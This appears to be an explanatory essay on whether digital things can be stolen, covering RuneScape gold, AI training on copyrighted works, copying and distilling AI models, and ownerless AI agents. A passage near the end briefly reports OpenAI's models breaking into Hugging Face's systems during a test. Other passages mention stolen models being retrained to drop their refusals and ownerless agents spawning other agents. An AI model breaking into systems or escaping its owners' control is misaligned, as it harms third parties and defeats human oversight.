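In November 2025, in *Yeates v The King*, the Court of Appeal in the Australian state of Victoria held that a person can steal bitcoin. Victoria's definitions of theft and property are identical to those in the Theft Act. The judges accepted that nobody can steal mere information, but they took "information" to mean knowledge. They counted bitcoin as intangible property because one person's use of it prevents another's and because it exists independently of the code that represents it.

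Two British statutes address the civil side of the question. English law traditionally divided personal property into physical things that someone can possess and rights enforceable in court, and it was unclear where digital assets belonged. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be property even if it fits neither category. The Act leaves judges to decide which things qualify. Scotland has its own property law, and its Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026 includes rivalry in the definition of a digital asset.

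According to Lewis Silkin's *Pixel plunder* (2026), *Lakeman* was the first reported decision on such questions about in-game assets after the 2025 Act. But the Court of Appeal based its decision on the Theft Act. The Law Commission, whose work led to the 2025 Act, had thought most digital files and in-game purchases very unlikely to qualify as property. The same gold pieces might therefore count as property in a theft trial but not in a civil case.

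The judges were willing to accept this difference. They pointed out that someone can steal illegal drugs from a dealer, although no civil court would help the dealer get them back. The law of theft exists partly to keep the peace, and people may fight over things that none of them has a right to own.

### Whether judges are stretching property too far

One objection is that the gold belongs to nobody in particular, or only to Jagex. Under Jagex's terms, virtual currency is "not your own private property", and the company may cap or delete players' balances. The Law Commission provisionally thought that game items do not qualify as property, mainly because they exist only inside a system that the developer owns and controls through licences. It may seem strange that an employee steals from players by taking something his employer is allowed to delete.

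The Court of Appeal answered that the Bank of England can withdraw a banknote at any time, and that a person who hires a car has the use of it until the owner takes it back under the terms of the hire. A thing can also be stolen from someone who only possesses or controls it. Lakeman could have stolen gold from players who did not own it, just as a stranger who takes a hired car steals it from the hirer as well as the owner.

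A stronger objection is that the court's test is circular. Theft means taking property, but the test defines property as whatever people would describe as capable of being stolen. Everyday speech is an imprecise guide to what should be a crime. In *Dowling*, the American judges insisted that legislators should define crimes and that courts should read criminal statutes narrowly. The Court of Appeal accepted that it could not fill a gap left by Parliament. But it knew of no other offence that would adequately punish someone for taking the gold, since the Computer Misuse Act would cover only the break-in.

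The judges also relied on a more precise test from *Attorney General of Hong Kong v Nai-Keung*, a 1987 case in which a company director sold the company's textile export quotas. The Privy Council held that he could steal the quotas because they were freely bought and sold, and because dishonest dealing could deprive the owner of their benefit. Gold pieces pass both parts of this test. Ada's program fails the second part when Ben copies it, because she can still use and sell it. The judges therefore broadened what counts as property but still required a loss, which is close to what Green's zero-sum account of theft recommends.

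The test leaves some hard cases. TechnoLlama's *If Runescape gold is property* asks whether the game's golden capes are property too. A cape that players cannot trade would fail the first part of the test, though its owner might value it more than gold she could replace. Jagex warns that it does not normally refund players who fall for in-game scams. After *Lakeman*, some of those scammers might be committing crimes, and a jury would have to decide whether a trick was dishonest or just part of the game.

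CMS's *From pixels to property* suggests that the decision's reasoning may influence civil courts. If players owned their gold in civil law, they might be able to challenge Jagex when it deleted a balance or closed the game. The Court of Appeal did not have to consider this, because it decided only what can be stolen.

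## Training AI on copied works

When a company trains an AI model on books, songs or code, authors have more trouble saying what they lost than a player whose gold pieces disappear from a game account. The authors still have their works, and no human being reads most of the copies.

### Where the copying happens

Suppose a company is building a model that writes software and wants to train it on Ada's program. The company can copy her work at four points.

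1. Collecting: the company gets the program by buying it, finding it online or downloading it from a pirate site.
2. Storing: it puts the program in a dataset with millions of other works, and may keep it for years.
3. Training: its computers take one passage after another and have the model guess each next word or symbol. They then slightly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, to make the right answer more likely.
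4. Output: the finished model responds to users. Most of what it writes appears in no source, but it sometimes reproduces a passage almost word for word, which engineers call memorisation.

Lawyers also ask whether the trained model is itself a copy. Verfassungsblog (2025) treats this question separately from training and output. Ada's possible losses vary from step to step.

| Step | What Ada can lose |
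|---|---|
| Collecting | One sale, and secrecy if the code was private |
| Storing | Some control, since the copy may leak |
| Training | Nothing, except a fee she might have charged for this use |
| Output that repeats her code | Sales to anyone who uses it instead of buying the program |
| Output that does the same job with different code | Customers |

The lost sale at the first step is easier to establish than it was with Ben, who might never have bought the program. A company that needs it for its business can easily afford £50.

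### The pirated library

Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and had also bought printed books, scanned them and thrown away the paper. In June 2025 the federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. He allowed the scanning because each file replaced a paper book that Anthropic had paid for, so the number of copies did not grow.

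Alsup described the pirated books as stolen, writing that Anthropic would still be liable for a book "it earlier stole off the internet" even if it later bought a copy. But the authors had sued for copyright infringement, and the copying had not deprived anyone of a book.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material. But Anthropic had already won on training and was paying for the pirated library. The sum is also a poor measure of what the authors lost, since few books cost close to $3,000. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and Anthropic faced a trial on those terms. Like the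 $100,000 that the Jacques won over their field, the payment makes more sense as a penalty for ignoring an owner's right than as compensation.

### Training and the author's market

American judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. Judge Alsup was not troubled that Claude might help people write competing books. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more competition.

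Two days later Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same court, rejected that comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which thirteen authors had brought over Meta's Llama models. Schoolchildren grow up to be individual writers, but a model lets one person produce countless books with very little time or skill. Chhabria thought these new books could harm sales of the books used in training even if they copied nothing from them. He doubted they would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but thought they might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

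Meta still won, because the authors offered almost no evidence of such harm. They had argued mainly that Llama could repeat their books and that Meta had cost them licence fees. In tests, Llama reproduced no more than fifty words of any of their books. Chhabria thought the argument about fees was circular, because an author can always claim to have lost the fee for the disputed use. (Green objects in the same way to the idea that a copier steals the money he should have paid.) EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both judges ruled only on the facts before them.

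The first American appeal ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A start-up called ROSS wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions in plain language. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the engine, using thousands of headnotes to frame the memos' questions. ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes, because the engine returned only passages from judgments, which are not under copyright.

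Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, called the dispute in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair because its purpose was highly similar to Westlaw's and it hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. Thomson Reuters won even though the rival product repeated none of its sentences. Losing customers would not have been enough to win. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports Thomson Reuters's argument that ROSS could have built its engine from the judgments it already had, and nobody could have sued ROSS under copyright law for winning customers that way.

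The ruling's reach is unclear. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quotes the trial judge's view that harm to a "potential market for AI training data" was enough, the kind of loss Chhabria dismissed as circular. Mills reads the appeal ruling as excluding fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging, but the court mentions only competition and similar purpose when it summarizes its reasons. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges took care to say that ROSS's engine was not generative AI. A group for copyright owners still thinks generative AI companies should worry (Madigan 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule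 that nobody can own the wording of an idea when there are only a few ways to express it. That is a natural worry about headnotes, since Westlaw's editors generally follow the judge's own language.

The European Union has a specific rule instead of a general test. Companies may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owners have reserved their rights, so an author who says nothing has in effect agreed. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, said in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that this exception generally covers the training of language models. His view may be provisional, because he considered the question hypothetical in that case and warned that he sometimes gives only a provisional view on such questions (Szpunar 2026).

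### Whether the model is itself a copy

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine authors. According to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026), GEMA won in the Munich Regional Court on 11 November 2025. The court had to decide whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a song's lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the words in the memorised lyrics often had probabilities close to 100%, so the model could hardly continue the lyrics in any other way. EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", so it is hard to object that the lyrics existed only as weights. The judges also refused to apply the exception for text and data mining, because the lyrics stayed in the model without serving any further analysis.

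The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American company Suno over six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno's music generator could reproduce them from fairly simple prompts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. CMS reports that Suno blamed its users' prompts, but the court held the company responsible. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the German judges applied American law to training in the United States and rejected fair use. They ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training there and to stop offering the model in Germany. Neither decision is final. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that OpenAI's case is before the Munich Court of Appeals.

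English judges have so far taken a different view. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain, and its claim about output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, as Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) recounts. It was left arguing that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, which the High Court rejected in November 2025. Sidley's *UK First Copyright vs AI Decision* (2025) quotes the court's finding that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works. Using infringing copies to make something does not turn the result into an infringing copy.

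Getty argues that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). The judge who gave Getty permission to appeal thought the point could affect software in general. Getty took the argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*), and the High Court's ruling on this point stands unless the appeal succeeds.

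The English and German rulings may be compatible. A famous lyric is short and appears on thousands of websites, so repeated training on it can fix it in the model's weights, while an ordinary photograph may appear in the training data only a few times. According to Pinsent Masons, some experts deny that models store works at all, saying the information is scattered in tiny pieces that come together only when somebody enters a prompt. But a compressed music file also contains no recognisable notes until software decodes it. If a simple prompt reliably produces the whole lyric, the model must hold enough information to reconstruct it.

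It matters less to Ada whether the model is a copy than whether it outputs her code. If the model has memorised her program but no user ever retrieves it, she loses no sales, though anyone who has the weights might one day extract it.

### Answers that replace the article

Szpunar advised on the case in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot retrieved news articles from the web and used them to answer users' questions. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his advice, which does not bind the judges. According to Rijo's *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026), the two main dangers for Google are getting past a paywall to retrieve an article and giving an answer that reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.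 Google would be responsible if such answers were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible steps to prevent them.

Szpunar would let anyone reuse the facts in an article, because the publisher's right protects its investment in the article and not the news itself. Gemini could therefore report all of those facts in different words, and readers might still skip the original. Publishers also complain about losing readers this way, but on Szpunar's reasoning they could not sue over it if Google had obtained the article lawfully.

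### Whether a model learns as a reader does

Technology companies say their systems study works to learn to create new content, according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025). If Ben bought Ada's program, studied how it worked and wrote a better one, he would owe her nothing. On this view, a company that trains a model on the program does the same by machine, and Ada still has everything she had.

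The second half of this argument assumes that only scarce things should be property. Kinsella would not need to compare a model to a reader, because he thinks a company may process any text on its own computers. The comparison matters more to people who accept copyright as a bargain but want to show that it does not cover training. They say that a model takes only ideas and methods, which copyright leaves free so that later authors can build on earlier work.

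One objection to comparing AI training with human reading is that a reader makes no copies while the company makes several. This is weak on the bargain view of copyright, because a copy that nobody reads replaces no sale. A better objection is that the law has a reason to leave readers alone that does not apply to companies. Palmer asked whether authors might sue people for remembering their books. Such a right would control people's minds, but a rule that made companies pay for training would not. The comparison also does not excuse building a library of pirated books, since a student who may learn freely from a textbook may not take it from the shop without paying.

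Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* says that training lets a system "learn like a child would", but also points out that Stable Diffusion could not work as it does without Getty's pictures and many others. The case for authors starts from this dependence.

### Consent, payment and scale

The complaint about consent relies on the owner's right to exclude. If Ada owns the program in this sense, copying it for training wrongs her even if the model never repeats a line and she never loses a customer. But no author has ever had a right to stop people from learning from a published work, so her complaint must be about the copying itself. The European rule lets her refuse, though not everyone can use it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that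 they can. A small publisher that depends on Google for its readers may not feel free to refuse.

GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* argues for payment as well as permission. The argument relies partly on the view that makers own what they make, or at least deserve something for it. Hettinger's example of several people lifting a car raises a problem for this view, because a model draws on millions of works and would write almost equally well without Ada's. She deserves very little, although all the authors together deserve a great deal. A collecting society can deal with this by charging companies one fee and dividing it up, but somebody still has to choose the shares. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could lead to a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, while creators'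 consent and the distribution of revenue remain unsettled.

People who think copying is wrong but not theft can argue that AI companies should pay for the works they train on because otherwise they are free riding. Writers also learn from books without paying every author, but they usually buy some of those books and write their own for others to learn from. A company that pays for none of the works it trains on, and forbids others to train on its model's output, has less claim to use works without paying every author.

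Learning from works on a large scale is not obviously wrong in itself, since if one person may learn from Ada's program, so may a million. Scale matters mainly to people who see copyright as a bargain between authors and the public, because a rule that lets everyone learn freely may have suited authors only because humans learn slowly and write few books.

### Substitutes that copy no sentence

Suppose the company's model writes a program that does the same job as Ada's without using any of her code. Half of her fifty customers choose it, and her income falls from £2,500 to £1,250. Cara, who wrote a rival program from scratch, could cause Ada the same loss without wronging her.

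Kinsella would say the same of the company. Someone who believes in a right to exclude could object to the copy that the company made for training, but not to the new program, which contains nothing of hers. The labour argument might entitle her to payment for her contribution, but not to keep her customers. Her best complaint is that the company, unlike Cara, unfairly used her own work to win those customers. ROSS did much the same to Thomson Reuters. But Ben could also study her program and then compete with her, so the complaint holds only if there are good reasons to treat companies differently from human learners.

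On the bargain view, her lost income matters only if it leads to fewer or worse programs. People like Ada would stop writing programs that cost between £1,250 and £2,500, but the public would lose nothing if the model supplied equally good ones for pennies. The public would lose if the model's programs were worse, or if later models needed new human work that nobody had a reason to write any more. Chhabria's worry about the next Agatha Christie concerns this kind of loss. Displacement studies measure how copies of a work affect its own sales, so they can't show whether the worry is justified. If the harm is real, it falls on readers as well as authors, and it is a reason for legislators to change the terms, perhaps by taxing AI companies to fund new work.

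The company could also have trained its model only on programs whose authors had agreed and been paid. If that model cost Ada the same £1,250, she would have no more complaint against the company than against Cara.

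## Copying an AI model

Companies that train models on other people's works also worry about rivals copying the models. Suppose Ada now runs a company that has spent £100 million training a model. She keeps its weights secret and charges people to use it. Ben could copy the weights without her permission. He could also use distillation, which means asking Ada's model many questions and training his own model on the answers. If Ada had published the weights, as some developers do, he could simply download them.

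Ada still has a working model in all three cases, but her other losses differ, as does the law that might help her.

| | Ben copies secret weights | Ben distils the model | Ben uses published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Lost to Ben, and to everyone if he leaks them | Kept for the weights, weakened for the abilities | Given up when she published |
| Lead time | Lost almost at once | Shortened | Given up when she published |
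| Revenue | Lost if customers move to his copy | Lost if customers prefer his model | Lost if customers run it themselves, which she could foresee |
| Control over misuse | Lost | None over his model | Given up for good |
| Law that might apply | Trade secrets, computer misuse, perhaps copyright | Contract, perhaps trade secrets or fraud | The licence, if it binds him |

### Copying secret weights

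If Ben gets the files that hold the weights and has enough computer chips, he can run the model as well as Ada can. Her customers would notice nothing, because her own copy would keep working.

Ada's most measurable loss would be lead time, the period in which nobody else can offer a model as good as hers. Suppose the model earns £15 million a month while it is the best available and £2 million a month once someone else sells one as good, and that newer models replace it after a year. If a rival needs the whole year to catch up, Ada earns £180 million and makes an £80 million profit. If Ben catches up after six months by distilling her model, she earns £102 million and makes a £2 million profit. If he copies the weights on the day of release and starts selling the model immediately, she earns £24 million and loses £76 million.

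On the bargain view, the case for protecting Ada's weights is stronger than for most songs, since someone who copies them to sell a rival service competes for her customers. But the lost lead time does not make Ben a thief. If Cara matched the model within six months through her own research, Ada would earn the same £102 million, and Cara would have wronged nobody.

It is doubtful whether copyright covers weights. Karim (2026) points out in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that American law requires a human author. Engineers choose a model's training data and design, but an automatic process sets the weights. Given the Munich court's ruling on song lyrics, if a model's weights contain a copy of a lyric, someone who copied them in Germany might infringe the songwriter's copyright without infringing any copyright of the developer's.

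Trade secret law fits better, because the weights are valuable and the developer guards them. Congress widened the American offence after Sergey Aleynikov's case, so it could now apply even to a model that a company only uses internally. In England, Ada could sue Ben for breach of confidence, and prosecutors could charge him over the break-in, but neither action would help her much against strangers once he had published the weights.

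### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known American prosecution over AI secrets concerned the equipment for training models rather than model weights. The defendant, Linwei Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own, Zhisuan. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) describes the documents as covering Google's custom chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, less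 than two weeks before he resigned.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes a description of his conduct as "a calculated breach of trust". That phrase fits better than "theft", because Google still had the documents.

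In August Judge Vince Chhabria, who had also decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, threw out the espionage convictions. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The trade secret convictions stood because they require no link to a foreign state. Google still had the material and had lost only its exclusivity, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says "the material is still gone". If Ding's lawyer was right, nobody but Ding had obtained the copies.

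Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine of $2,500 according to Miller or $25,000 according to Business Today. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

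### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a model learns from text that people wrote. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. Engineers adjust the student's weights until it answers as the teacher would. Good worked answers to hard problems are scarce on the internet, but a teacher can produce them on request, which saves the student's developer much of the cost of research. The student may be much smaller than the teacher, and its weights need not resemble the teacher's.

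Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique "widely used and legitimate" but objects to rivals using it without permission. A developer that distils a rival's model needs continued access to that model to keep up with new versions. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios argued that distilled abilities might not hold up as developers get better at detecting the practice. Someone who has copied the weights does not have this problem, because the copy will keep working unchanged.

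### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June it told American senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges in about two months, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute.

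That September, the National Security Agency, the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI also issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say these companies have made it the core of their strategy, in breach of American companies' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of producing the distilled data.

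The agencies say in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek kept updating its models later that year, so the agencies may have been wrong only about the dates.

DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge by saying that V3 learned from data collected by crawling the web, and that the company had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. V3 could still have learned unintentionally from the many ChatGPT answers that people have posted online. The six companies did not immediately respond to the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek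 Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day by calling the claims groundless, accusing the United States of "double standards" and saying that American companies distil models too. The ministry had responded similarly in July over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. According to a translator's note in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while defending distillation as widespread. These claims are compatible, but the ministry would need to defend distillation by Chinese companies only if its denial were false.

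### Whether distillation is theft

People who call distillation theft usually begin with how much the student's developer saves. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes congressman Pat Harrigan, who thinks Chinese companies can stay six to twelve months behind American ones while spending 5 to 10% as much, and calls this "distill and steal". Ada's answers exist only because she spent £100 million, and Ben uses them to win her customers, much as ROSS used Westlaw's headnotes.

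Unlike when he copied Ada's program, Ben lied about who he was to get an account, and he promised not to train a competing model on the answers. Some developers hide the step-by-step reasoning that their models produce before answering, and the agencies accuse the Chinese companies of extracting it. This is the strongest part of the case, because Ada's answers are hardly secret when anyone can pay for them, but she deliberately withholds the reasoning. American trade secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper way of getting a secret, though it allows people to work one out by studying a product they have lawfully obtained.

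Karim argues that distillation is a kind of learning. He imagines a student who attends a brilliant professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and later teaches a condensed course. Distillation copies no code or weights. A model's answers have no human author, so he thinks they have no copyright to infringe. Developers' terms typically give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, so it would be awkward for Ada to accuse Ben of taking something of hers.

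The comparison with a lecture leaves out how Ben gained access. He is more like a student who enrolled under a false name and signed a promise not to set up a rival course. But if he had used his real name and Ada's terms had allowed what he did, his model and her losses would have been the same. She would then have no complaint unless she had a right over the model's abilities, and she has no such right against Cara. Ben therefore wronged Ada by lying and breaking his promise, and by breaching her confidence if he extracted reasoning she had kept hidden, but he did not steal the model.

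Someone who made Ada no promise is in an even better position. If one of Ada's customers posts thousands of the model's answers online and Cara trains her own model on them, Cara has not lied or broken a promise. Kinsella and Palmer would say that Ada has no claim against Cara.

### What Congress has proposed

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American officials have extended an old complaint about the theft of intellectual property to distillation. The main proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), has the word "theft" in its title. It was introduced in April to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed-source American models. A House committee approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It has not become law, and Hansen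 (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November.

Supporters of a new law say existing laws are poorly suited to the copying of AI models. According to 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, American prosecutors can rarely reach people abroad who break computer misuse law. A company suing over trade secrets would struggle to prove which of its model's answers gave a rival's model which ability.

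The bill's critics say its definition of the offence relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect change what counts as a federal offence by editing its website. The critics want the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and the systematic extraction of a model's abilities. This definition is better because it punishes the lying, which is wrong whoever owns the model's answers. The critics also object to a proposed public list of offenders, since the government might rely on companies' accusations without checking them.

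Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced a more modest bill in October. It would have a federal standards body write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The body would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of models. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

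### Whether developers can complain

Many people think that AI companies have no right to complain. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside the $1.5 billion the company had agreed to pay authors over pirated books. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese company's research institute, accused American developers of trying to "kick away the ladder".

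This charge does not show that distillation is harmless. If a company wronged authors by training on their books, a rival that trains on the company's model does not put that right. The authors get nothing, and their work now helps a second company that hasn't paid them. The law also does not require a victim of theft to be blameless, so a person can be guilty of stealing from a drug dealer.

The charge does limit the arguments a developer can use. Suppose Ada trained her model on millions of books without asking, and said that a model learns as a reader does, taking ideas and leaving every author with her book. Ben can say the same about his use of her model's answers. If she replies that he used her work to build a substitute for it, authors can say that of her. If she relies on her £100 million, authors can reply that they worked for years too. Hettinger's example of people lifting a car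 would also apply to her, since she gave the last push to something that millions of writers had already helped to lift.

Ada can still complain that Ben lied to her and broke a promise, provided she did not do the same to get her own data. A developer that bought its books or took only pages that anyone could read is in a stronger position than one that ignored websites' terms or downloaded a pirated library. But unlike the authors, who had copyright in their books, Ada may have none in her model's answers, which weakens her position.

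### Weights that the developer has published

A developer that publishes its model's weights deliberately gives up exclusivity, usually to win users or to let other people improve the model. Anyone who downloads the weights has permission, and can do wrong only by breaking the licence, which may forbid certain uses. If weights have no copyright, a licence can't bind strangers the way copyleft does, so it doesn't bind someone who gets the files from a friend and never agreed to it.

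The agencies' advisory lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights in 2025 for anyone to download, change and use commercially. It is hard to see what Moonshot took from OpenAI by distilling a model it could have downloaded for free.

The position is less comfortable if a company distils a secret model and then publishes the student model. DeepSeek's models are among the most used on international platforms for open models, according to Dawn. If the accusations are true, people who have never dealt with an American developer can now use models with some of the abilities of that developer's own. Like the New Yorkers who picked up Coca-Cola's formula in Palmer's example, they have broken no promise. American politicians have responded partly by competing. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)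 describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### Harm to other people

Copied weights could do the most harm to people who never owned any part of the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance, cyber operations and biological misuse. Anthropic could disrupt them because the users' requests passed through its own computers. If a gang ran a copy of Claude on its own chips, Anthropic could not see what the gang was doing, close its account or add new safeguards. The gang could also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Distillation carries a similar danger, because the student model may learn the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

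The victims of such a gang would have a serious complaint, but not about theft. If Ada had given the gang her weights, it would have stolen nothing, and the people it defrauded would still be harmed just as much. Similarly, a man who steals explosives from a quarry wrongs its owner by stealing them and wrongs the people he injures in a different way. Ada might even share the blame for the harm if she had guarded dangerous weights carelessly.

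A model can also harm strangers when its developer has every right to it. Hansen recalls that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. She still supports the Model Theft Act because she thinks slowing Chinese rivals would give American companies time to develop AI safely, and Whitesides makes a similar argument for his bill. This argument justifies Ada's exclusive control by its benefit to everyone else, so its strength depends on how well she uses the extra time. Whether or not copying is theft, it is a reason to require strong security for dangerous weights and to think hard before publishing them. It gives no reason to protect a model that could do little harm.

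### AI systems without a traceable owner

A copied model may be passed on so many times that nobody can say who owns it, and some AI systems may lose their owners in other ways. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and pays its own bills. If the record of its ownership disappeared, it would keep running. An AI agent might also create other agents that nobody asked for. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns such agents.

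Fagan mainly worries about tax. If an ownerless program prepared people's tax returns and paid no tax itself, it could undercut businesses that pay tax. Owners would then have a reason to cut the visible link to their programs while still benefiting from them. He argues that ordinary property rules can deal with this.

1. If someone can trace the system to its originator, the originator owns it. Lawyers call this accession, and it is also why the owner of a cow owns her calf.
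2. If nobody can trace it, but it runs on a server that only one person or organisation uses, that person or organisation owns it, again by accession.
3. If nobody can trace it and it runs on a large hosting company's servers, it belongs to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it.
4. If capturing it would cost more than it is worth, the government or a charity pays a bounty to whoever captures it.

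The rule of first possession comes from Roman law, under which a wild animal belonged to whoever caught it. Applying it to an ownerless AI program is appealing partly because somebody would become responsible for the program's taxes and the harm it did. But a captured deer has no copies, while a program may be running on fifty servers at once. If Ben captures one copy and Cara another, both can claim to have been first, and neither controls the other forty-eight. A bounty would therefore have to reward people for finding or shutting down all the copies.

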